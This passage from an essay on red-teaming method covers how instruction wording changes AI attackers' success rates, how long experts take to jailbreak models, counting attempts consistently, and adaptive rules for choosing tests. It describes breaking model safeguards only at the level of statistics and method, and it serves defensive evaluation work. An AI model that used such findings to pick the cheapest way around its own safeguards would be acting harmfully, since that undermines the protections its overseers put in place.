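The wording of the instructions also matters. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) rewrote the instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and gave them to an AI attacker, which produced 22,500 attacks on five models. The attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad type of harm, 16.1% for a narrower type and 17.3% for a specific harm.

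Those averages combine results that differed by type of harm. For physical harm, broad instructions worked best, partly because well-guarded models refused specific requests, such as how to make the poison ricin. For psychological harm, the most specific instructions worked best. A team that doesn't know which kind of case it faces has reason to give some testers broad instructions and others specific ones. However, all the testers in this experiment were AI models, and people may respond to instructions differently.

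The National Research Council committee was also concerned about scripted exercises. It described TOPOFF 3, then the most comprehensive US terrorism-response exercise, as practice in responding to attacks the organisers had written in advance. The committee wanted red teams that had immersed themselves in the enemy's culture and tactics.

### Recording effort

Recording only whether an attack worked leaves out how hard it was. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found a way past the safeguards of every AI system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail record would show no progress. But AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measured how long its experts took. For requests related to biological misuse, one model took 40 times as long to break as another released six months earlier.

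The effort needed to break safeguards can differ just as much within one model. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, testers needed about five hours to break a model's safeguards for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The speaker attributed the difference to companies' investment in protecting that one area. An opponent who would accept either kind of help will take the ten-minute route, so the red team should use these times when estimating what he will choose.

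An hour of a tester's work is not equivalent to an hour of an attacker's, because the attacker may be less skilled or may have a whole department working for him. The price of jailbreaks provides a partial check. The hypothetical company in Clymer and colleagues' safety case offers to buy jailbreaks on the black market whenever they cost less than a novice attacker might spend.

Teams also need to count attempts the same way each time, because an attack's success rate depends on how many tries it gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of success rates are unsound for reasons like this. Two rates can be compared only if they measure the same thing under similar conditions and success is judged reliably. A team that wants to know whether its repair helped should therefore use the same goals, rules and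 number of attempts before and after.

### Do some selection rules find more than others?

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) provides the clearest comparison. It replayed 824 recorded trials of an AI agent handling 70 airline customer-service tasks, using different rules for choosing which task to run next. More harmful failures counted for more, so a mistaken payment outweighed a mistaken search. In 50 trials, taking the tasks in turn found 25% of what a perfectly informed tester could have found. Choosing tasks by their observed failure rate found 67%, multiplying that rate by the harm found 82%, and the most elaborate rule found 86%.

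This is good evidence for learning from results as they come in, which all the successful rules did. It is weaker evidence about adaptive opponents, because the airline tasks didn't change in response to the tests and nobody repaired the agent between trials. The scoring also gave full credit each time the same task failed, so a rule could do well by repeating a known failure. A red team would rather have that failure fixed and look for another. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also warn that a task with few trials should be considered unexamined rather than safe.

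Mishra's system comes closer to the procedure described here, because it uses a Stackelberg game to model an attacker who chooses a path through the software, and it updates its estimates after each search. On 847 known Linux flaws, its severity-weighted yield per unit of budget was 1.4 times that of a similar system without the game. The yield fell by 31% when Mishra froze the estimates, and by 21% when he replaced the game with a simpler rule that balances what has worked against what is untried. But the attacker existed only in the model, and these results measure how quickly the system rediscovered old flaws, not whether fixing them would have stopped a real attacker.

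Other work is at an earlier stage. *RedTWIZ* (2025), from a red-teaming competition, compares cycling through attack strategies with using rules that favour those that have worked against a particular defender. Kim and colleagues propose, as a direction for research, using a Stackelberg game to divide human and AI reviewers among areas such as coding, medicine and law.

No published study appears to have compared red teams that used different selection rules on similar systems and recorded which systems real attackers later broke. Such a study would be hard to run because serious attacks are rare and defenders rarely publicise them. The case for scoring attacks separately for each defence therefore rests on the reasoning that attackers would switch attacks in response to defences, and on evidence that some do.

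### When a static score is good enough

The extra columns don't help if the opponent doesn't respond, or if his response wouldn't change the choice of test. Accidents are the obvious case, since they involve no opponent. Mass attackers who use automated tools also hardly respond to a single defender's repairs. The defender should still use an updated forecast, such as EPSS, rather than last year's score.

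A fixed likelihood score also works against an opponent who can't see the defence or can't switch attacks. The unit should be careful about assuming either, because an opponent can discover a repair if its camouflage fails, and one who has no alternative attack today may be preparing one.

Static scores are also useful for a first sorting. A team with 300 possible attacks can't fill in a table for all of them, but rough ratings can reduce the list to a dozen or two. It is safer to rate attacks by their harm and by what the opponent would need than by how often they have happened, because rating by past frequency would remove every new method at the start.

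The table and the static ranking sometimes put the same test first, as they do with the drone unit's camouflage, so the unit needed the table only to choose its second test.

### Objections

The procedure takes more work than a single ranking. Four attacks and five possible states of the defence already give 20 likelihoods, and a real list would be longer. But the unit calculated all 20 from three estimates about the opponent's means and an assumption about how he chooses, so a spreadsheet can redo them in seconds when one estimate changes. Most of the added work is in testing, because software can repeat a thousand old prompts overnight but can't do physical jobs such as repainting the trucks.

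Specific payoff estimates are easier to check than a likelihood score, as in adversarial risk analysis, though a sceptic might say they are still guesses and the team has only exchanged one invented number for several. Kim and colleagues agree that estimating payoffs is a central difficulty. The team can vary the estimates, as with the 27% threshold, to see which ones affect the choice of test. If the best test changes with every small adjustment, the team can't use the table to choose, and should spread its effort or ask for better intelligence.

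The list can include only what the testers think of, and the procedure only partly solves this. Feffer and colleagues write that an exercise can't certify the absence of harms that its instructions never mentioned. Free exploration and people from outside help, but an opponent may still think of something that none of the testers did, and a static ranking would leave it out too.

One objection to a reserve is that it wastes scarce time. In Maji and Ghose Chowdhury's comparison, taking the tasks in turn used about a third of the trials on tasks that never failed, while the best rule used under 3%. A team with time for only one test shouldn't keep a reserve. For a team with 20 tests, setting aside two takes at most a tenth of its effort and might show that a low rating was wrong. No study has established that a tenth is the right share.

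The National Academies committee pointed out that red teaming reveals vulnerabilities but doesn't directly settle trade-offs between defences. In the drone unit's table, once the known pattern is repaired, checking the labels removes 0.95 units of expected damage and verifying the updates removes 0.42. But if checking the labels costs three times as much, verifying the updates removes more damage for the money. Testers can find out whether an attack works and how much damage it does under each defence, which are inputs to the committee's optimisation model. Engineers and budget officers have to supply the prices, and somebody with authority over the budget has to choose between the defences.
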